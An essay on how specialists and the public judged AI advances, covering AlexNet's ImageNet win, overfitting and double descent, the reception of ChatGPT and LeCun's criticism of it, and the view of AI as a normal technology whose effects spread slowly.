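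ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, labelled by people hired online. An annual contest based on part of it began in 2010. Contestants trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the program then had to label 150,000 photographs that were not in the training set. The contest's main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 99.5%.

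Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their entry, SuperVision, was a neural network now better known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had eight layers and 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first layer learned to detect simple features such as edges and blobs of colour, and later layers combined them. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards.

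The winning error rate makes the method look slightly better than it was. It came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's data had an error rate of 18.2%. But the runner-up had also averaged several programs, and the single network's error rate was still eight percentage points lower.

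### Why specialists were impressed

In a comment printed with Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones. An inventor can easily choose favourable examples, or put less effort into tuning the old method than the new one. The ImageNet contest removed most of these opportunities, because each team tuned its own entry and none had the labels for the test photographs.

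Chance could not explain the gap either. When an error rate p is measured on n test cases, chance typically shifts the result by √(p(1 − p)/n). With 150,000 photographs that is about 0.1 percentage points, and the gap was 10.9 points.

Specialists also knew how fast error rates usually fell. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, and by 2012 the best published result on the same photographs was 25.7%, an improvement of 2.5 points. The Toronto network reached 17.0% on those photographs, a further improvement of 8.7 points. That was more than three times the improvement of the previous two years, though two years is a short record for judging a normal rate of progress.

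AlexNet's method mattered as much as its score. The runner-up's programs used features that people had designed, while AlexNet learned its own from labelled examples. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recalled that most vision researchers had thought this impossible for natural photographs. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A method that learns its own features can be retrained for other tasks, so the result mattered beyond labelling photos. Within a year or two, most vision researchers had switched to deep neural networks, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three.

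Most people outside the field could not try the winning system, because running the team's published code required programming skill and a suitable graphics card. Even a public demonstration would have hidden most of the advance, which was obvious over 150,000 photographs but easy to miss over a few. If someone had tested the winner and the runner-up on eight random photographs each, the winner would have made about one mistake on average and the runner-up about two. In roughly two out of five such tests, the winner would have done no better than the runner-up. With ChatGPT, by contrast, anyone could type a question and be astonished by a single answer.

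### The expectation of overfitting

The training that helped specialists recognise the advance also gave many of them a reason to expect it to fail. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line. The line misses each point slightly but predicts an eleventh fairly well. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it may swing wildly between them because it has fitted the random errors in the measurements as well as the trend, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

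According to the classical theory, a model's error on new data first falls as the model gains parameters, because it can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to capture noise. The best model is at the bottom of this U-shaped curve. A standard textbook warned that a model with no errors on its training data "will typically generalize poorly", meaning it will do badly on new data.

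AlexNet had 50 parameters for every training photograph, which worried its designers. They calculated that each photograph's label, chosen from 1,000 categories, supplied only about 10 bits of information, too little to determine so many parameters. They trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and in two layers they switched off a random half of the neurons at each step so that no neuron could rely on particular others. The network overfitted badly without these measures.

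The classical theory was therefore right about the danger. But the obvious remedy it suggested, a much smaller network, would have been a mistake, because the team's results kept improving as the network grew.

### A network that could memorise anything

A few years later, an experiment showed how little the classical theory explained about such networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It correctly labeled every training photograph and 85.75% of new ones. The researchers then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a cat might be labeled a truck, and trained the same network again. It still matched every training label, but on new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the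 same as guessing.

The experiment showed that the network had enough capacity to memorise its training photographs, yet with true labels it still did well on new ones. A statistician could therefore no longer attribute that success to a lack of capacity to memorise. Deliberate restraints on the network could not explain it either, because the researchers had turned them off for both runs. Turning them on improved performance on new photographs only somewhat.

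The experiment ruled out an explanation but did not provide a new one. Ten years later, researchers were still discussing the puzzle, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) offered part of an answer. The researchers trained a series of simple models to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples, giving each more features than the last. At first the error on new digits followed the classical U-shaped curve. The error peaked when the number of features reached 10,000, just enough to fit every example exactly, and at that point the model was useless. Beyond the peak the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. The researchers called this double descent.

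A small example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose a model has one feature and must output 1 for its only training example, where the feature's value is 0.1. The weight on that feature has to be 10, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the value in a new case is 0.2, the model predicts 2, so an increase of only 0.1 in the input doubles the output.

If we add a second feature that has the value 1 in both cases, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training example exactly. If training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, the weights are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the prediction for the new case is 0.2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.01. The larger model fits the example just as well, and the small change affects its prediction far less.

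At the peak, so few sets of weights fit every point that the model must use extreme ones. With more features, many sets of weights fit every point, including some that produce smoother curves. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, their measure of the size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother. Smoothness helps only if the real pattern is smooth, which they argue is true of many real problems.

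They also cautioned that many networks for ImageNet were probably still in the classical part of the curve. They estimated that fitting all of ImageNet's labels exactly might take about a billion parameters, far more than AlexNet's 60 million. If so, comparing AlexNet's parameter count with its 1.2 million training photographs had made the danger look greater than it was. But the estimate may be too high, since Zhang and colleagues got a standard network to fit 95% of a million randomly assigned ImageNet labels.

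Efron had come close to this answer in 2001. He noticed that some successful new algorithms had more "knobs" than data points, and reasoned that they must contain a hidden bias towards certain solutions, which "has to be lurking somewhere inside the theory". The preference for small weights is such a bias. Although classical training led some people to predict failure, it prompted Efron to ask why these algorithms worked.

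### Breiman's two cultures

Efron was replying to Leo Breiman's complaint about their profession. Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant, divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% started by assuming a model of how the data arose, such as a straight line plus random noise. The other 2% treated that process as unknown and judged a method by how accurately it predicted cases held back for testing. When Breiman described a new prediction method to a prominent colleague, the colleague first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

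Breiman thought this habit was keeping statisticians away from interesting problems such as speech and image recognition, which young computer scientists were solving. He also disputed the standard advice to keep the number of variables small. One program used thousands of small geometric features to read handwritten digits and misread only 0.7% of them, close to the limits of human performance.

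David Cox, a leading statistician of the time, replied that predictive success was not the main reason to choose a model, and that a model should also connect with what scientists already know about the subject. Efron thought the 2% was too low and added that the whole point of science is to open up black boxes. Their objections are strong in medicine, where researchers want to know what causes a disease as well as who will get it. They are weaker for a task like sorting mail, where, as Efron admitted, any method that reads the addresses correctly is good enough for the post office.

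Someone from the larger culture could see AlexNet as 60 million numbers that give no insight into vision, much the same complaint the conference had made about LeCun's paper. Someone from the smaller culture would notice that it eliminated two-fifths of the mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede's objection that the Riemann proof gives no insight is similar to the first reaction.

But Breiman couldn't tell from his standard which method would eventually win. In 2001 he considered support vector machines, a rival technique, more accurate than neural networks, and he was probably right on the evidence then available.

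### Michael Jordan's objection to the name

Michael I. Jordan, a professor of computer science and statistics at Berkeley, accepts machine learning but objects to calling it artificial intelligence. His 2018 essay, *Artificial intelligence — the revolution hasn't happened yet*, argued for less hype and for an engineering discipline centred on people, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Some years earlier, IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* attributed to him the view that computer vision was no further along than physics was when Newton sat under his apple tree.

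Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, applies the argument to language models. He writes that their methods are "fully in the ML tradition", because developers still adjust the parameters of a large predictive system step by step. The main novelty was the data, human language in enormous quantities. Their fluent output made the systems resemble human beings, which brought the term "AI" back into fashion. He thinks a language model could just as well be compared to a culture, since it draws on the writing of a great many people.

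At a conference near Paris in February 2025, he said that if people had kept the name "machine learning", "we'd be having a much more sober conversation today". HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* reports that he also called the plan to build a superhuman AI and save humanity with it "nonsense". In May 2026, he argued in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* that talk of superintelligence was a harmful distraction for young researchers.

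Deep-learning researchers can accept most of Jordan's history and still reject his conclusion. Krizhevsky and his co-authors say that AlexNet grew out of networks that several groups studied in the 1980s. They argue that those networks disappointed people because the method needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Once both were available, the method could do things it couldn't do before. Jordan's history supports a low estimate of technical novelty, but it does not show that the capability is small or will stop growing.

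Deep-learning researchers also disagree among themselves. At the same conference, LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, and he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, which includes training with checkable rewards. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he was still telling audiences in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI. His claim about text may be true, since developers no longer train models on text alone. His advice about reinforcement learning looks poor now that a model trained partly with it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

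### Where good statistical habits mislead

Testing a system on new cases protects well against wishful thinking, but it only covers cases like those in the test. The usual theory assumes that training and test cases come at random from the same source. Jordan gives the example of a hospital that uses records of past patients to predict how a new one will respond to a treatment. The prediction should come with a measure of its uncertainty, which should grow if the records are old or come from somewhere else. So a member of the public raises a good statistical question when she doubts a contest score because her own photographs look nothing like the contest's.

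Base rates, or how often something has happened before, can mislead when conditions change. Neural networks with many layers had a poor record in 2011, so a careful forecaster would have given AlexNet little chance. The record was accurate, but it came from a time of small datasets and slow computers. The classical rule about overfitting has a similar history. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians missed the second descent partly because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features and so never built models large enough to show it.

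Statisticians also learn to distrust anecdotes, such as the short conversations that won over ELIZA's users. But the number of examples needed depends on the claim. Showing that a system is reliable takes many cases, while showing that it can do something at all may take only one. If an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that single proof would be enough to show that it can help with a problem that hard.

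## ChatGPT in 2022: a public breakthrough that researchers called unoriginal

Test scores had shown AlexNet's importance, but they would have made ChatGPT look like a minor update. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who helped build ChatGPT, said it scored about the same on standard benchmarks as the models the company already offered. Heaven (2023) interviewed him and three colleagues for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, three months after the launch, and all four were still puzzled by the public's response.

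### What was new on 30 November 2022

OpenAI had offered GPT-3, a pretrained language model with 175 billion parameters, since 2020. Its customers were mostly programmers who built the model into their own software. By January 2023 more than 300 tools ran on it, most of them for businesses, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired 40 contractors to write and rank the answers for this training.

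They then tested the models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model almost certainly stored fewer facts, but it was better at doing what people asked.

When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the tuned model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of requests with good answers before each new request. Few people other than practitioners knew this technique. Tuning therefore helped a novice more than it helped someone who could already get good answers from GPT-3, which may be one reason practitioners later saw a smaller advance than the public did.

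People's preferences don't directly measure capability. Human feedback made the model worse on some public tests, including one of French-to-English translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss only by changing their method. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied much of the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often.

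OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, made with the same methods and slightly different data. The company started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. It then put the tuned model on a web page that anyone could use for free. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that the conversations had improved the model a good deal, so OpenAI had changed the model as well as adding the chat page.

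Two days earlier, OpenAI had released another GPT-3.5 model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, which could follow more complex instructions than its predecessors (VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022)). Probably few people outside the field have heard of it. The two models came from the same series and had much the same training, so those similarities can't explain why only ChatGPT became famous. The remaining possible explanations are that ChatGPT was free, had a chat page and was trained on conversation. OpenAI introduced all three at once, so we can't tell from the launch how much each mattered.

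### What OpenAI's staff expected

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, but returned to it that November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company.

According to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on the company's internal messaging service, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The accounts differ on the highest guess, unless they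 describe separate events, but in both nearly everyone guessed at least ten times too low.

These were forecasts of adoption, and the staff had some evidence for them. They had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. In September 2026 Brockman recalled that the company had paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that many testers did not know what to talk to it about. Meta had also just failed with two similar systems. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 was sometimes incoherent or offensive, and Meta took down the demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days.

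Fedus told Heaven that he knew the odds were against ChatGPT because so many general chatbots had failed before. Anyone who relied on base rates would also have expected little from it, as they would have from AlexNet in 2011.

There were some encouraging signs. The team had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Average usage figures would not show such heavy use, but a few enthusiasts out of 50 may be a better sign for a free product than mild interest from everyone.

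Most of the staff's remarks about their low expectations date from after ChatGPT succeeded, when a modest account made a good story. Their guesses about user numbers are better evidence because they made those before the launch.

### LeCun's case

In January 2023 the journalist Cade Metz asked LeCun at an online event whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI laboratory with breakthroughs, as it did OpenAI. LeCun's answer appeared in ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He went through ChatGPT's components and said where each had come from:

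- Google had invented the Transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017.
- Yoshua Bengio, a researcher in Montreal, had built the first neural language model about 20 years earlier.
- LeCun himself had advocated training of the kind used in pretraining since before OpenAI existed.
- DeepMind had pioneered training on human feedback.

The last of these credits is only half right. Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to a 2017 paper that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together about simulated robots and Atari games.

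LeCun thought OpenAI had done good engineering with known science. He compared ChatGPT to Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and to Sebastian Thrun's driverless car, which won a race in 2005. He also said that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar technology. He thought Google and Meta had not released a ChatGPT of their own because they had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".

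Many researchers shared Yann LeCun's view of ChatGPT's techniques. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* adds that the profession had embraced GPT-3 more widely than ChatGPT. If so, a language model had already impressed researchers about two years before ChatGPT impressed the public.

### The objection that he worked for a rival

LeCun worked for Meta, an OpenAI competitor, and defended its failed product Galactica. On Twitter he said that Galactica made up less than ChatGPT did, and he blamed Galactica's reception partly on prejudice against Meta. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false.

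OpenAI's own staff agreed with LeCun that ChatGPT was not especially novel. Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making its models do what users want, told Heaven that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". Fedus said the company had not wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars at the time, which gave its employees a financial reason to exaggerate the novelty. Their agreement with LeCun is therefore more convincing than another rival's would have been.

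LeCun's claim that OpenAI was not ahead of other laboratories is weaker. Outsiders can learn about methods from papers, but they cannot judge an unreleased model that way. According to Brockman, GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. LeCun had probably not seen OpenAI's best model when he made the comparison.

He also conceded in his tweets that if ChatGPT was now better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying people to label it. By that account, releasing ChatGPT gave OpenAI an advantage over a laboratory with the same methods but no users.

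### The objection that usability is an advance

Carpenter accepted LeCun's history but thought it was incomplete, because ChatGPT had reached a certain threshold of reliability and captured people's imagination. He expected products that were "well put together", in LeCun's phrase, to have the advantage for now.

Leike's version of this objection concerns research as well as packaging. He said that ChatGPT was easier to access, tried to be helpful and was better aligned with what people wanted to do with it, and called this "amazing progress". Ouyang and colleagues had begun their paper by pointing out that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. Getting a model to do what someone asks is therefore a separate technical problem, and solving it deserves credit.

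But most of that credit belongs to InstructGPT, which had been available for ten months when ChatGPT was released. A researcher could regard training on human feedback as a major advance and ChatGPT as a minor one without contradicting themselves.

### Which claims were true

LeCun said he was correcting a public perception that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough far ahead of everything else, and he was right that its methods were not a breakthrough.

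LeCun's other famous phrase, "nothing revolutionary", is harder to judge because he did not repeat the words "in terms of underlying techniques". As a statement about social impact, it was soon wrong. Many schools banned ChatGPT, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" to defend its search business. LeCun was still talking about techniques, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily think he was predicting that little would change.

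On capability, both sides had a good case. ChatGPT could do little that was new compared with the GPT-3.5 models programmers were already using, but it could do far more than the customer-service bots and voice assistants most people knew. People were right that computers could now do something remarkable, and wrong only to suppose that the change had happened that week. It had taken more than two years, mostly in products that OpenAI had never advertised to the public.

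OpenAI's employees judged ChatGPT's novelty correctly but badly underestimated its social impact. Brockman told Forbes that none of them had thought "This is really useful", yet more than 30 million people had used it within two months of its release.

### Why builders misjudge a first encounter

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, explained to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be." The staff had already worked with GPT-3, InstructGPT and GPT-3.5, each a modest improvement on the one before.

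Measuring surprise in bits shows the effect of gradual exposure. Suppose three improvements lead from an old system to a new one, and observers give each improvement a 50% chance once the previous one has arrived. A builder who watches all three gets 1 bit of surprise from each, spread over two years. Someone who knows only the old system would have given the new one a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and so gets 3 bits in a single evening. The builder's total is also 3 bits, but all of it came before launch day.

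Habituation explains the staff's indifference better than Weizenbaum's idea that understanding a program destroys its magic. If understanding were the cause, GPT-4 should have bored them too, since they had built it themselves. Yet Brockman recalls that from their first conversation with it, they thought it would obviously change the world. They understood both models equally well, but only GPT-4 was new to them. Brockman was speaking four years later, when everyone knew how GPT-4 had turned out, so he may be overstating the staff's foresight.

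OpenAI's staff also compared ChatGPT with GPT-4, which the public could not yet use. Brockman says that whenever OpenAI has a new model, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one". The public compared ChatGPT with whatever they had used before. Brockman thinks his mistake was to judge ChatGPT against GPT-4. He expected people to love GPT-4 and planned to use ChatGPT to get the company's servers ready for it, but he did not think people would want GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT ran on.

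Builders also see far more of a model's faults than ordinary users do, because they spend much of their time looking for them. Leike said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model before the launch. Schulman worried most that it fabricated facts, and Fedus told The Verge that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in January 2023 that such systems are impressive in a first demonstration, "but you see it a hundred times, and you see the weaknesses".

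Altman's two impressions are compatible, because one good answer can show ability but not reliability. In 2022 the staff were mostly thinking about reliability, while new users were mostly reacting to ability. A user who wanted a poem or a recipe could also tolerate errors that would have made a tool for doctors unusable.

Builders cannot predict how other people will use a system. OpenAI's customers had given it little reason to expect chat to become so popular, since chat made up only 8.4% of the requests in one of the InstructGPT datasets. The team considered limiting the product to meetings, writing or code until Schulman argued for keeping it general. In the first 24 hours, by Kahn's account, people asked ChatGPT to debug a program, invent a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, write a Seinfeld script and answer medical questions. Many students had it do their homework. A few hundred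 employees would have struggled to think of all these uses, let alone guess which would spread.

Users also learned from one another. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. Each one suggested something to try, which probably solved the problem that had defeated the early testers, who had nobody to copy. If that is right, even a careful trial with 200 separate people would have underestimated demand, because part of ChatGPT's appeal depended on many people using it at once. Leike was more cautious about the causes, and said "We don't know" when asked what had made it spread.

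OpenAI's staff later stopped underestimating ChatGPT's growth. The company aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported that it was only about to reach that number at the end of July 2026. In 2022, insiders had guessed at least ten times too low. The later target was about seven months too early, a much smaller error, and by then they had years of data on how people used the product.

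### ChatGPT and LeCun in late 2026

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and over 100 million of them paid for it, according to OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. It had 900 million weekly users in February. Brockman estimated in September that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week.

These figures are conclusive evidence of adoption but weaker evidence of how much ChatGPT has changed people's work, which is the slower part of diffusion, because a person who asks one question a week counts as much as one who uses it all day. Brockman himself doubts that people who use it in place of a search engine get the full benefit of more intelligent models.

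LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over a billion dollars to develop what he calls world models. These predict the state of the world after a given action, so that a machine can compare actions before choosing one. His objection to language models has broadened. In 2023 he said that OpenAI's methods were not new, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now calls the whole approach a dead end.

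He has also made some concessions. At a festival in Cannes in early 2023, he described chatbots such as ChatGPT as "typing, writing aids" (AI Business' *WAICF '23* (2023)). In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because those subjects have predictable sequences. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, gives his main argument that understanding the physical world must be much harder for a machine than understanding language. He reasons that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

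The example of the teenager is good evidence of a gap in what machines can do, but it doesn't show that developers of language models can't close it. His explanation of the models' success in mathematics is less convincing. Mowshowitz reported that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 was hardly a predictable sequence.

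LeCun has a large stake in a competing approach, as he did in 2023, but this time the staff of the leading laboratories do not agree with him. He told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence.

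## AI as normal technology: judging an advance by its use

OpenAI's staff knew ChatGPT's methods and test scores but could not guess how many people would use it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a theory of why methods and test scores are such a poor guide to how widely a system will be used. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. It argues that each stage has its own speed and that the large economic and social effects come with diffusion, over decades.

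The word "normal" misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not calling AI trivial. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will determine its own future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. How well a new model performs should therefore not change whether people accept their view.

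The theory is hard to test against the news. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that many readers find its core idea, that a long causal chain connects capability to social impact, almost tautological. Its claim about how long that chain takes could more easily be proved wrong.

### What slows each stage

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed a measure and limits for each stage. Benchmarks measure new methods, and researchers slow the development of these methods by herding into the same few ideas.

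A better way to judge an AI product is to study how much it improves people's work. Language models can pass the bar exam, but practicing law involves different tasks. A tool also has to do a task reliably, not just once. If a model invented a court case in one brief out of fifty, a person would have to check all fifty.

Surveys track early adoption, which moves only as fast as people learn new tools and become convinced they are safe. Economic statistics reflect the last stage, when organisations, laws and norms change. That stage can stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

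Late stages can also delay early ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an outline of the essay's argument, explains that developers need feedback from real use to improve their methods. Self-driving cars are the standard example. They need to encounter rare situations on the road to learn how to handle them, but people don't want them on the road until they can. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years. The argument is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a model can learn from checkable rewards before any customer uses it.

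Radiology shows how a practitioner can misjudge an advance by skipping the later stages. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, of the AlexNet team, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides include a projection that the profession will grow for decades, and he knows of no identified skill where radiologists outperform AI that would explain this growth. Hinton may have been roughly right about AI's capability but wrong about its effect on jobs.

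Narayanan concludes that people in a profession know much more than AI experts about what AI can do for their work. They know what the job involves, though they also have an interest in believing they are irreplaceable.

### The electric motor in the factory

The historical model comes from the Stanford economist Paul David. In the late 1980s, productivity was growing slowly even though firms had bought many computers, and Robert Solow joked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) answered that the same thing had happened with electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, according to David's figure as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

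Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been laid out for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept everything else. Productivity barely improved, according to the History News Network.

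The gains came from the unit drive, which gave every machine its own small motor. As *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains, factories no longer needed the shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they made more decisions and needed more training and different contracts. The big rise in American manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the light bulb.

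A company that gives its staff a chatbot to write the same weekly reports faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. The company might gain far more by finding out who reads the reports and whether it still needs them.

David's history shows that a technology can eventually have a huge effect despite weak early statistics. It can't show that weak statistics predict such an effect, because David was explaining a technology already known to have succeeded, and technologies that fail also have poor figures in their first decade.

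The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Electricity could not spread until power stations and cables were built, while a new model is available to anyone with a web browser on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it removes only one of many delays. A critic could add that an AI system might help to redesign an office, whereas an electric motor was no help in redesigning a factory. They answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, in regulations and the need for groups of people to agree, so a more capable system cannot remove them. That argument is convincing for hospitals and air traffic control, but less so for a new firm that has no old routines to unlearn.

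### Corrugated iron

The historian David Edgerton (2008) complains more broadly that people equate technology with invention and science with research, although most engineers are not inventors and most scientists are not researchers. His book *The Shock of the Old* instead follows the things people used, which through much of the twentieth century included the bicycle, the horse and the spinning wheel, according to Times Higher Education's *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance*. His publisher, Oxford University Press, highlights corrugated iron, which was so cheap, light and durable that it spread across the poor world as it never had in rich countries.

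In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, Shapin summarizes one of Edgerton's theses as "technological significance and technological novelty are rarely the same". LeCun judged ChatGPT by listing who had invented each component, which is the kind of history Edgerton objects to. A historian of use would ask what people typed into ChatGPT and what they had done before it was available.

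Historians can judge a technology by its use only after people have used it. A survey of American transport and industry in 1900 would have correctly ranked the horse far above the electric motor, but it would not have helped anyone plan a factory. According to Shapin, Edgerton himself thinks nobody is very good at predicting technological futures.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree about social effects, but they find technical progress easier to predict. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and who in 2021 described what he expected AI to look like by 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social predictions mostly got the direction of change wrong, which he conceded. If that pattern holds generally, practitioners' forecasts of what models will do deserve more trust than their forecasts of how models will affect society.

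### Adoption as a measure

Adoption has advantages over benchmarks. Sustained use by millions of people is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, which developers can raise by training a model on problems that resemble the test. Anyone can observe adoption without understanding the methods, and it reflects qualities that tests miss, as it did with ChatGPT.

AI use is hard to fake, but easy to exaggerate by choosing what to count. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that total included those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024 about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI, but their use of agents was still at an early stage.

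Adoption also depends on price. Stanford HAI notes that most generative AI tools are free or nearly free, which brings in people who wouldn't pay much for them. A free tool can still be worth a lot to its users. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. That estimate comes closer to measuring significance than a count of users does, because it reflects what people would lose without the tools.

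Countries with access to much the same models adopt them at different rates. *AI Use in the Real World* reports that between mid-2025 and early 2026, adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Adoption depends on the society using a technology as well as on the technology itself, so it is a poor guide to capability.

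### Whether generative AI spread unusually fast

Those who think AI is spreading at record speed usually count users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history, and compares its spread with how electricity, the internet and other inventions reached American households. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years.

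The two researchers object that computers were expensive while chatbots are free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use either. Although 40% of adults use AI, Narayanan's slides put its use at 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation must assume that people produce about 25% more per hour when they work with AI.

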